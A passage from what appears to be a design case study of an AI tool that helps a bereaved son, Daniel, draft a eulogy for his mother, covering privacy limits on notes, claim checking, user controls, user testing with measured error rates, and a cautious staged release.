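| Wrong tone | The draft sounds like a company announcement | 4 | Yes, Daniel rewrites it |

**Limits on generation.** Every note starts out private, and the model receives only notes whose writer has ticked "may be read aloud". The team could have instructed the model to be discreet instead, but it would only usually follow the instruction. With this restriction, the model can't reveal a family rift recorded only in private notes, although a writer could still tick the wrong box.

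The model may write linking sentences and general remarks about loss. Every claim about Ruth must be supported by a note, and a second model removes any that isn't. When the notes lack detail, the tool asks a question, such as what Ruth did on Sundays. When they conflict, as when one child says she worked as a nurse for 18 years and another says 20, it asks Daniel. It never writes as Ruth, even on request. If a note suggests that someone is in danger, the tool stops drafting and uses a fixed, kindly worded message to ask about suicide and offer ways to reach a person.

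On screen, each claim about Ruth appears with a link to the note it came from and the name of the note's writer. The copy Daniel reads from has neither, but the saved copy keeps the links.

**Control.** Daniel can ask for three different openings, which does no harm because an opening line needn't make any claim about Ruth. The tool never overwrites a sentence he has changed. His sisters can see which parts of their notes he plans to use and withdraw any of them before Friday. After the funeral, the family can export the notes and delete everything. Daniel can turn the drafting off and just answer the questions, which leaves him with an outline in his own words.

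Testing starts with eight bereaved people, who comment on the fixed screens using notes about an imaginary family, much as in the Suffolk study. Then 60 people who have given a eulogy in the past few years bring notes about the person they eulogised, and a relative of each participant checks the draft. The 60 drafts contain 1,800 claims, 27 of which have no basis in the notes.

That is an error rate of 1.5%. If errors fall at random, a eulogy with 30 claims has about a 36% chance (1 − 0.985³⁰) of containing at least one. To get that down to one eulogy in 100, the model could invent only about one claim in 3,000. The team doesn't expect to manage that, so the tool requires Daniel to confirm each claim about his mother with a tap before he can print the reading copy. Confirming them all takes perhaps three minutes.

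In a final round, 100 people use the tool with this step, and another 100 get only the questions and the outline. In the first group 96 people finish a eulogy, compared with 81 in the second, and those who finish are equally content with what they wrote in both groups. Two eulogies in the first group still contain an unsupported claim, and with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 7%.

With the draft, 15 more people in 100 ended up with something to say than with the outline, so the team decided to release the generated text. The team starts everyone with the questions and offers a draft only to those who get stuck. If the outline had done as well as the draft on every measure, the team should have dropped the generated text.

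The larger doubt is that Daniel, who lost his mother on Sunday, will probably check the draft less carefully than the testers, who had lost someone years before. Tests with people further from their loss can't show how much less carefully. So the company first releases the tool through twenty funeral homes, where a staff member goes through each draft with the speaker. Six weeks later it asks the speaker and one other relative, if they agree to be contacted, whether anything in the eulogy was untrue or should have stayed private. The team writes down in advance that it will withdraw the drafting and keep the questions if one private note is read aloud or if more than two eulogies in 100 contain invented claims.
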